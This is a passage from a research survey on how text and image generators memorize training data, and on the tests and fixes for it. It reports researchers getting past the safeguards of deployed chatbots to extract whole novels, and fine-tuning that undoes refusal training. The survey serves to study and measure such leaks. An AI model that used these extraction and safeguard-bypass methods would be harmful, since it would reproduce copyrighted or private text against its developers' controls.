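Unlike most methods in this section, the goldfish loss has also been tested on large models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it to further train models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact copying fell to about the level for articles left out of that training. Copying rose slightly in the larger model, probably because the model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens during its original training. *Apertus*, a family of open models from Swiss universities with 8 and 70 billion parameters, was trained with the goldfish loss from the start. According to *Apertus*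 (2025), overlap with planted books stayed at about 0.18, even for passages that appeared 128 times.

Altered copies are the method's main weakness. If one token changes, the hash changes for the next 13 tokens, so the program may skip different tokens there. With k = 4 and three versions that differ often enough, only one token in 64 would be skipped in all three, and the model would learn the rest. Liu and colleagues trained a model on altered copies of a text, and it learned to complete the text without ever seeing it intact. They note that this closely resembles goldfish training with changing gaps. *Apertus* also reports that near-duplicates can defeat the method.

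Hans and colleagues say their method "comes with no guarantees". It prevents long recitations much better than it hides which texts the model trained on. An attack could still identify more than 60% of the planted articles as training data while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others.

### Memorization in removable neurons

Deleting what a model has memorized is difficult after ordinary training. Wei and colleagues tried three deletion methods on their largest model, and all three also damaged similar passages that the model was supposed to keep.

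In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories, some repeated 128 times, and on random strings repeated equally often. They tried to find and switch off the neurons that stored the repeated text. One technique removed the random strings with little damage to the model but struggled to remove the stories, apparently because the model stored them in neurons it also used for ordinary language. This suggests that tests using random strings as canaries can mislead, since a technique that works on them may fail on prose.

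Their alternative sets some neurons aside before training:

1. Keep 70% of the neurons in certain layers active for all text, and put the other 30% in a separate pool.
2. Give each training passage an identifying number, which determines the part of the pool that is active for that passage.
3. Train as usual, with the same part of the pool active each time the passage appears.
4. Switch off the whole pool when training ends.

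Training on other text gradually overwrites what the shared neurons store about any one passage. The pool neurons are active less often, so they keep such details better, which reduces how much the shared neurons have to store. An earlier design let repeated passages change only the removable neurons. It worked badly because the model learned less from the repeated text and its other neurons came to depend on the removable ones.

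Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary training, the models predicted repeated stories far better than new ones. Switching off the pool closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new text about as well as ordinary models did.

Closing half the gap may leave plenty of text that a determined person could extract, and the researchers did not test this. The method also needs to recognize repeated passages. It still worked when 10% of the identifying numbers were wrong but did much worse at 50%, so altered copies would be a problem here too. The idea is promising, but there is no evidence yet that it works at a useful scale. The larger model trained on only 2 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what commercial models use.

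### Fewer passes, dropout and weight decay

The simplest change is to train on the data fewer times. In a small model that Carlini and colleagues tested, a canary's exposure was 3 after one pass over the data and 8 after three. On a smaller dataset, exposure peaked at the tenth pass. That was also when the model was best at predicting new text, which is the point at which developers normally stop training. Stopping earlier would reduce both memorization and the model's quality.

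Each pass over the training data shows the model every text again, so the results for planted books probably apply to repeated passes too. Xu and colleagues found no exact copying beyond 50 tokens for excerpts that a model had seen fewer than eight times. In large commercial models, fewer passes would mainly reduce memorization of sources that developers repeat on purpose. Xu and colleagues also found that smaller batches, with more frequent updates to the weights, modestly reduced memorization for the same amount of computation.

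Dropout and weight decay, which OpenAI lists among its measures against copying, did not keep models from memorizing canaries. Carlini and colleagues trained ten models at each of several dropout rates from 0% to 90% and found no significant reduction in exposure. Rates above 30% also made the models less accurate. Weight decay made a model better at predicting new text but had no effect on exposure.

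These models had 600,000 parameters, so the results might not hold for much larger ones. Hans and colleagues used weight decay in all their training, including for the 7-billion-parameter model that reproduced 84 of 100 articles. Weight decay wasn't enough to prevent copying when the training text was repeated many times.

The gradient clipping and noise used in differentially private training worked far better in the same small model. They reduced exposure from 31 to about 3, even with so little noise that the privacy budget was a billion, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee. The model's error on new text rose by about 8%.

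## Extraction tests on finished text models

Outsiders can prompt a finished commercial model and check how much training text it reproduces, but they can't retrain it to see how different training data would change its output.

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested GPT-2 by generating a large amount of text and picking out 1,800 passages that looked memorized. They confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* later reported that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the prompt is longer. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past ChatGPT's safeguards and recovered training text, including a verbatim passage of just over 4,000 characters. They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with a large collection of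 web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

### The prefix-suffix test

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a training document, prompts the model with the first 50 (the prefix), and checks whether it produces the next 50 (the suffix). The model usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Each passage then needs only one attempt and gives a yes-or-no result.

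Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorized almost perfectly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked the wrong 37th token, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. If that token had been correct, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest of the suffix.

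The paper proposes calculating the probability p that the model produces the suffix when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many deployed models do. The chance that the model produces the suffix at least once in n tries is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the Pythia example, p is 16.2% if the model chooses among its 40 most probable tokens at each step. The chance of at least one exact copy is 1 − 0.838¹⁰, or 83%, in ten tries and 97% in twenty. The tester can calculate p without generating any text, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the suffix tokens. This works for open-weight models, but commercial services usually don't reveal the probabilities.

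Greedy decoding and random sampling can give very different results. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 training emails from Pythia 2.8B, while random sampling with a practically unlimited number of tries could extract 9%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what a casual user would see. A user sampling randomly from Pythia 2.8B would need about 17 tries per email for 1.3% of the emails to have an even chance of appearing. The choice of method can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under random sampling.

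### Searching for near-verbatim copies

Both methods, as described so far, count only exact copies. Allowing small differences makes the calculation much harder because each passage has many variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix. A tester could generate continuations and count the close matches, but might need about 100,000 continuations per passage for a reliable estimate.

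Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use a search that costs about as much as generating 20 continuations:

1. Give the model the prefix and keep the 20 most probable next tokens.
2. Extend each of these 20 continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, which makes 800 candidates.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and extend them again, until they reach 50 tokens.
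4. Keep all 800 candidates from the last step, and add up the probabilities of those that are within five edits of the original suffix. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

The total probability of the near-verbatim continuations that the search finds can't exceed the true chance of a near-verbatim copy, because the search's only error is to miss some of them. The search works well for memorized text because the model gives such text high probability at nearly every step, so the search is unlikely to discard it. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 72% chance of producing one with up to five edits.

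The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extractable under random sampling if its probability was at least 0.1%. A 50-token suffix reaches that level only if the model gives its tokens an average probability of at least about 87%.

| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
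| Random sampling, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, with greedy decoding and exact matching, found less than a quarter of the passages that the most sensitive test found. The rates for new Wikipedia text, which the model had never seen, stayed close to zero.

A reader would hardly distinguish many of the additional copies from the original. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable only when the researchers allowed edits, and the chance of an exact copy was zero for 80% of these. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed only in the spacing around a dash.

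### Books in open-weight models

These percentages are averages over many passages, but an author wants to know about one book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

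They ran the 50-token test with exact matching every ten characters through each book, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that falls within at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

By this measure, most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but at a threshold of 0.1% its coverage was 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and close to 100% for George Orwell's *1984*. The table uses higher thresholds and compares *Harry Potter* with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

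| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels. Pythia's small size may explain why it memorized so little of *Harry Potter*, but the two Llama models are nearly the same size. Newer Llama models typically memorized more than older ones of similar size. Models from other developers memorized less. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. However, neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has disclosed whether it trained on Books3.

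Defendants in copyright suits have cited low average rates to argue that memorization is a rare bug. The average for Llama 3.1 70B is only 0.6%, but the model has memorized at least one book from beginning to end. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization, because the extent of memorization varies between books, sometimes even between books by the same author.

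High coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the whole book from the model. The tester supplies the 50 tokens before each suffix, so a user would already need about half of the book to recover the rest this way. Llama 3.1 70B, however, could continue *Harry Potter* from the first few words to the end using only its own output. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

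### Books in deployed chatbots

The models in the book study continue whatever text they receive. A deployed chatbot is also trained to answer questions and refuse some requests, and it may have an output filter. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether books could still be recovered from four such systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They used thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized.

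The researchers gave each system a short passage from a book's opening and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying more text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the text, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

A long output may drift away from the book and return to it later, so the researchers needed a way to count only substantial copying:

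1. Find the runs of words that match the book, in the same order as in the book.
2. Join runs that are separated by no more than two words, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the number of words in the book.

A 100-word match with a novel would not happen by chance. The score is probably too low, because it ignores shorter copies and passages reproduced out of order. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the systems were trained, and none of the systems could continue it.

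The table shows the best run for each system on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

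Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They adjusted the settings separately for each system to recover as much text as possible, and bypassed safeguards in only two. GPT-4.1 also scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the text with a more intensive procedure that supplied the first sentence of every chapter, so GPT-4.1 had memorized more than the 4% in the table.

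*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to recover. Most runs yielded no more than 10% of a book, and none of the systems even began to reproduce Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same novel because it retold the opening scenes with the original characters but in different words. This isn't extraction, but a court might still consider it an infringement.

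The procedure still worked on some of these systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers notified the companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the percentages above may not apply to them. The newer models may have better safeguards, but they may also have memorized more, as newer Llama models did.

### Refusal training

To train a chatbot to refuse, a developer collects requests it should turn down, such as a demand for the full text of a novel. The developer then adjusts the weights so that a refusal or a short summary becomes more probable than the text itself. The model becomes much less likely to start reciting, but the memorized text can stay in the weights because the training rewards the model only for its answers.

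Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta has published versions of this model from before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned the assistant version on Haruki Murakami's novels, training it to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then tested it on books by other authors, giving it summaries but none of the books' prose.

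Each book's score was the share of its words that appeared in the output as part of a matching run of at least five words, not counting phrases already in the summary. The score reached 92% before instruction tuning and fell to between 10% and 25% afterward. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised it to between 50% and 80%. The model can't have learned other authors' wording from Murakami's novels, so that information must have stayed in the weights throughout.

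Refusals may not be the only reason for the drop. An assistant given a plot summary normally writes a new passage based on it, as GPT-4o did before fine-tuning. Its output matched only 7% of the average book, and never more than 26 words in a row. Instruction tuning may have hidden the memorized text mostly by giving the model a different task, but in either case it didn't remove the text.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. After fine-tuning on one author, they scored 49% on average on books by other authors. To find out why, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on *The Handmaid's Tale* with different fine-tuning data. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long copies, even though the task was the same. Liu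 and colleagues suggest that training on text the models have probably seen before reactivates what the models memorized. This explanation fits the results, though they tested it on only one book.

The average of 49% overstates the copying because it counts runs as short as five words, which can easily match by chance. About 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which make up roughly 3% of an average book. But the copying was unmistakable for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

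Refusal training can therefore work well against ordinary requests and still fail against someone who can fine-tune the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services. Google's output filter still blocked some of the copied text.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, in any order. For *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned both on Enron's emails. They gave both models the text before each of 3,000 email addresses. For 213 of the addresses, the ordinary model had at least an even chance of revealing the address within 10,000 tries. For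 the diffusion model, the count was 16 when it filled in one token at a time and zero when it filled in all the tokens at once.

A prefix test may underestimate how much these models leak, however, because they can also use the text that comes afterward. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reproduced 0.18% of passages exactly when given the first 50 of 100 tokens, and 0.41% when given 25 tokens at each end. The difference was larger for redacted emails. The model restored 16% of hidden addresses from the preceding text alone and 40.5% from the text on both sides. An ordinary model of similar size recovered 36% from the preceding text, and about 50% when the attack also used the text that followed. Diffusion models therefore seem to leak less than ordinary ones, but by a much smaller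 margin than prefix tests suggest. Both studies measured leaks of text that the researchers had recently fine-tuned the models on, so the rates for ordinary pretraining data may be quite different.

Wang and Asokan also instruction-tuned their model after it had memorized the emails. It then revealed fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before.

### What success and failure prove

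A long, distinctive copy is good evidence of memorization but, as in the retraining experiments, it doesn't show where the developer got the text. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web pages, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the longest passages they had extracted. When they ignored capitalization and punctuation, they found all but 13% of the passages longer than 150 words, so most of these could have come from web pages. A search for exact matches had missed about 90%, which seemed to suggest that the models had trained on complete books. Of the 81 books they tested, 80 are in well-known pirate collections. Training on complete pirated copies is a plausible explanation, but the companies could also have bought the books or found the text on other websites.

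A failed extraction test proves much less than a successful one. With an open-weight model, the tester can at least calculate the probability that a prompt will produce the passage. If that probability is tiny, the prompt isn't a practical way to extract the passage, but a different prompt may still work. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Parts of some books stayed below the threshold however much text the researchers supplied. A chatbot's refusal proves even less than a failed test on an open-weight model, because it doesn't reveal how probable the text was.

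## Extraction tests on finished image models

A tester can count the words that a model's output shares with a book, but copied pictures rarely match the originals exactly, so the tester must decide how similar two pictures have to be to count as a copy. Different choices give very different estimates of how much a model copies.

### When two pictures count as the same

The simplest measure compares pixels. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which reported the copied portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, defines the distance between two pictures as:

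distance = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Each picture consists of d color values between 0 and 1, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the ith values in the two pictures. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a distance of about 0.02 from the original. The generated portrait was 0.031 from the photograph, and the study counted any distance up to 0.15 as a copy.

A small distance doesn't always indicate a copy. When the researchers applied a strict limit of 0.05 to models trained on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies and green landscapes. They therefore checked whether one training picture was unusually close compared with the others. One generated sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but it didn't count as a copy because many other skies were about as close. Another generated picture was 0.07 from its nearest match and did count, because almost all other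 training pictures were more than 0.2 away.

Pixel distance can also miss obvious copies, such as a photograph that the model has flipped or cropped. Most later studies use SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a neural network that researchers at Meta built to recognize re-uploaded pictures on social media. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained it as follows:

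1. Take a large batch of pictures and make two altered versions of each, for example by cropping, blurring, changing the colors or adding text.
2. Let the network turn each version into a list of 512 numbers.
3. Adjust the network so that two versions of the same picture get similar lists and versions of different pictures get different ones.
4. Push each list away from the nearest list that belongs to another picture.

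The fourth step keeps the network from grouping pictures by subject. Two photographs of similar dogs should be far apart unless one is a copy of the other. The SSCD score is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' lists, and it equals 1 for identical pictures. Developers also use cosine similarity to find duplicate training pictures.

SSCD still matches some pictures that are not copies. Pizzi and colleagues count two pictures as copies only if they come from the same original, but warn that the network may also match separate photographs of one landmark. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports scores above 0.9 for pictures that shared a template but had completely different data and titles. It uses the recommended threshold of 0.75, at which 90% of flagged pairs in a standard test were real copies. That test contained 10,000 copies among 50,000 pictures. Image generators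 copy less often than that, so a larger share of matches would probably be false.

### Copies of a part

Some copies reproduce only part of a training picture. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) calls outputs "template verbatims" if they keep a training picture largely intact but vary some of it. For example, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) found that Stable Diffusion put the same sofa from its training data under different paintings in about 20% of the pictures generated with the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" in the prompt.

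A single score for the whole picture works poorly when a generated picture combines parts of different photographs, such as a car from one and a tree from another. The picture can't score as very close to both photographs, because they would then have to be fairly close to each other, and they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also tried splitting each picture's list of numbers into chunks, comparing the chunks separately and keeping the highest score.

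Researchers tested ten detection methods on artificial copies. SSCD, one of the ten, scored almost 100 out of 100 at finding the source when half of a picture was copied. When they pasted a single object or background into another picture, SSCD scored only about 67, and no other method did better. Studies that rely on SSCD are therefore likely to undercount partial copies.

### Two early studies with very different rates

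Two well-known studies tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* looked for nearly exact copies where they were most likely:

1. Find the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates and use their captions as prompts.
2. Generate 500 pictures for each caption, each from different random noise, for a total of 175 million.
3. Flag a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures are nearly identical. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so repeated results suggest memorization.
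4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training data.

This test found 94 copies within the distance of 0.15, or 109 after the researchers checked the top 1,000 candidates by eye. (The paper says that the visual check added 13, which would make 107.) More than half showed a recognizable person. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random and generated a picture from each. They then searched 12 million training pictures for the closest match to each one. About 170 generated pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD score above 0.5.

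The first study found copies for 0.03% of its captions, about 60 times lower than Somepalli and colleagues' rate, even though its captions were chosen as the most likely to produce copies. The main reason seems to be that the two studies counted different things as copies. Somepalli and colleagues included pictures that reused a single object or background. To find repeated results, the first study divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by the tile that differed most. If Stable Diffusion drew the same sofa under a different painting each time, the tiles with the painting would differ, and the caption would probably not be flagged.

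Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model copied. Somepalli and colleagues searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed some copies. But 0.5 is a low threshold, and they report "a significant amount of copying" above it without counting how many of the 170 pictures were real copies. The 0.03% figure leaves out most partial copies and applies only to heavily duplicated pictures.

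*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* also tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, and extracted 23 pictures using the 1,000 most duplicated captions. The paper calls this rate significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Stable Diffusion test also included hundreds of thousands of less duplicated captions. A test on unusual pictures is better evidence that Imagen memorized more. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

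### Signs of memorization during generation

Comparing every output with billions of training pictures is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of memorization in the generation process itself. At each step, a text-to-image model usually predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. It then exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

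The number s, often around 7, sets how strongly the text guides the picture. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the size of the difference in parentheses as a warning sign of memorization. The difference is small for an ordinary prompt such as "a dog on a beach", which fits many pictures, but large for a memorized prompt, which steers the model toward one picture whatever noise it started from. The method can detect memorization within a few generation steps and estimate which words are responsible.

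The pull can be understood as a slope. Imagine a landscape in which each point is a possible picture and its height is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it for a certain prompt. A memorized picture is a narrow peak. For a perfectly round peak of width σ, based on a bell curve:

slope = distance from the peak / σ²

At the same distance, a peak half as wide is four times as steep, so a strong pull suggests a narrow peak. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) shows that this reasoning works while there is a lot of noise. When little noise is left, the log-probability is much steeper in some directions than in others, and the size of the pull distinguishes memorized prompts less well. The direction of the pull then becomes informative, because a memorized prompt pulls more nearly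 in the direction the model would take without it. A score that combines the pull's size and direction can identify memorized prompts before generation begins, at least about five times faster than the best earlier method.

Another sign is the size of the steps the model takes as it removes noise. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps in a small set of ordinary generations, such as 50, and treated a step as abnormal if it was more than about three standard deviations from the average. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, its detector ranked a memorized prompt above an ordinary one more than 99.9% of the time. The unusually large steps also explain why memorized pictures sometimes have garbled details.

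These methods judge the picture as a whole. In *TACO*, Gu, Wang and Wang (2026) tried to find which part the model is copying. They measured how sharply the landscape curves for each part of the picture and found that memorized areas stand out near the end of generation, in the same place from one step to the next. Combining the measurements from the last two of 50 steps gives a map of the copied area, so a fix can change a copied sofa and leave the painting above it mostly unchanged.

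### Fixes during generation

A developer can respond to these signs by changing the prompt, the starting noise or the guidance. The developer can add random words to the prompt, or adjust the numbers that represent it, until the model is less likely to reproduce a memorized picture. Some starting noise steers the model away from that picture early on. The program can also weaken, delay or reverse guidance for the first few steps.

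The fourth is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. Memorized prompts tend to concentrate attention on a few positions. One earlier method suppresses attention to the marker for the end of the prompt, where it is often unusually high. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) found that this helps with copies of whole pictures but not with partial ones. For partial copies, attention to that marker is no higher than normal, and it is even lower in the early steps. The paper's method instead looks for unusual peaks in each prompt separately.

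They combine this with a change to the guidance:

prediction = without prompt + s × (altered prediction − without prompt) − r × (original prediction − without prompt)

The original and altered predictions both use the prompt, but the altered one is computed with less attention on the suspicious positions. The last term pushes the image away from the memorized one. That alone can make the result incoherent, so the middle term guides it toward a different target. The paper reports that, of the methods compared, this one reduced both whole and partial copies most consistently, with equal or better image quality.

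It is hard to prevent copying without ignoring what the user asked for. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread attention from each word to its neighbors during the first steps of generation, then double the weight of all the prompt's words. If all the attention was on one word, spreading leaves about 40% of it there, and doubling raises this to about 80% of the original amount. The word that triggered the copy therefore has less influence than before, even though the prompt as a whole has twice as much.

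One test compared the new method with one that changes the starting noise, using 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten pictures for each. At one setting, both methods had an average SSCD similarity of 0.2265 between the generated and training pictures. The new method's pictures matched their prompts slightly better (0.2731 against 0.2647 on a standard measure) and scored higher on predicted human preference (−0.24 against −0.35). The new method therefore lost less quality, but these scores don't show how much either method loses compared with the unaltered model. The average similarity could also hide a few prompts that still produce copies.

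Huang and colleagues report an even stronger result with a program that limits abnormal steps as they occur, so the model doesn't have to restart the picture. The program reduced the memorization rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.0%, with high image quality, and added only about 0.01 seconds per picture.

The same kinds of fix look much less effective in Yu, Yang and colleagues' *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026). They tested the fixes on adapters, which are sets of extra weights that add a style or character to an existing model. The table shows results for an adapter they trained on Pokémon pictures and used with SDXL, a newer and larger version of Stable Diffusion.

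| Fix | Similarity to training pictures (SSCD) | Match with prompt | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 33.2 | 4.9 |
| Deduplicated training data | 0.63 | 32.8 | 4.7 |
| Differentially private training | 0.66 | 30.5 | 4.4 |
| Random words in the prompt | 0.68 | 30.0 | 5.1 |
| Adjusted prompt | 0.71 | 29.8 | 4.6 |
| Reversed guidance | 0.78 | 33.4 | 4.9 |
| Guidance away from detected copies | 0.56 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
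| Filtered adapter weights (gentler version) | 0.62 | 34.3 | 5.7 |

Changing the prompt reduced similarity only a little and made the pictures match the user's request less well. Reversing the guidance increased similarity slightly. The most effective fix relies partly on searching the training pictures, which people who download an adapter usually don't have. Pokémon pictures resemble one another, so some of the remaining similarity may not be copying. Even so, methods that work on the standard prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 evidently don't always work elsewhere.

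### Removing pictures from the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a fix that acts during generation, but a change to the weights would be more permanent. Two methods from 2024, NeMo and Wanda, disable or remove the parts of the network that respond most strongly to a memorized prompt. NeMo switches off individual neurons in the attention layers, and Wanda removes about 1% of the weights in certain other layers. Afterward, most of the prompts known to be memorized no longer produced copies.

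*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pruning had removed memorized pictures from a text-to-image model. Such a model converts each prompt into an embedding before generating an image. The researchers started with the embedding of a memorized prompt and adjusted it in 50 small steps to make the pruned model reproduce the original picture. They then generated ten pictures and counted the original as still memorized if at least one had an SSCD score above 0.7.

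A search like this might force a model to draw any picture at all, so they needed a control. They ran the same search for training pictures that the model had not memorized, and at most 2% passed the test. It took more than 500 steps to reproduce such pictures reliably. (After 50 steps they had an average SSCD score of 0.48 without being copies, which suggests that the threshold of 0.5 in the study by Somepalli and colleagues may have let in some mere resemblances.)

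| Model and treatment | Pictures reproduced from the original prompt | Pictures reproduced after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The pruned models had therefore kept most of the pictures. Pruning had mainly broken the link between each picture and its usual prompt, much as refusal training can leave a memorized book in a language model. The control makes the search a convincing test of memorization, but the search requires a copy of the original picture, so it doesn't show that an outsider could recover an unknown one.

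The researchers also explain why removing a few weights fails. They searched for one picture from 100 random starting embeddings, and every search found it. These embeddings produced quite different activity inside the network, so a pruning method would choose different weights depending on which embedding it examined. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda eliminated the memorized pictures but badly damaged the model's ability to generate others.

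Retraining all the weights worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeatedly searched for embeddings that made the model reproduce a memorized picture, then trained it to respond to them with similar but different pictures, mixing in ordinary training data to preserve quality. Afterward, the search recovered only 2% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0. Image quality, by a standard measure, improved slightly for version 1.4. But the researchers used the same kind of search to train the model and to test it, so a different search might recover more. Before starting, a developer also has to know which pictures the model has memorized.

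The filter that Yu and colleagues propose for adapters avoids that requirement. It splits an adapter's changes into separate directions and weakens those that share little with the main directions in the original model's weights. The reasoning is that a new style builds on what the original model has already learned, while memorizing a picture requires separate changes. As the table of fixes shows, the filter reduced similarity without loss of quality, but only from 0.74 to 0.62. Nobody seems to have tested the filtered adapters with a search like the one Kowalczuk and colleagues used.

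### Reliance on old models

Much of this research uses the same few hundred prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, both released in 2022. Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that version 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. Later developers selected and deduplicated their training data more carefully, so memorized pictures are rarer and harder to find.

A prompt is on the list because an earlier method found it, so a detector that is almost perfect on the list may still miss pictures that are harder to extract. Good results on these prompts are also less impressive because researchers have used them to develop many fixes.

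Webster extracted training pictures from the newer models Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and the commercial generator Midjourney v4, and found that systems with deduplicated training data still produced partial copies. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, and current image and video generators differ from them in size, design and training data, so the results give little idea of how often current generators copy.

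### Pictures without an identifiable source

Most generated pictures don't closely match any training picture, but they may still depend on particular ones. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by asking whether a picture would have come out differently if one item had been missing from the training data. Retraining a model for every missing item would take far too long, so they built generators from many smaller models and averaged their predictions:

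1. Assign each training picture to a different combination of the smaller models, always the same number of them.
2. Train each small model only on the pictures assigned to it.
3. Generate a picture with all the small models together.
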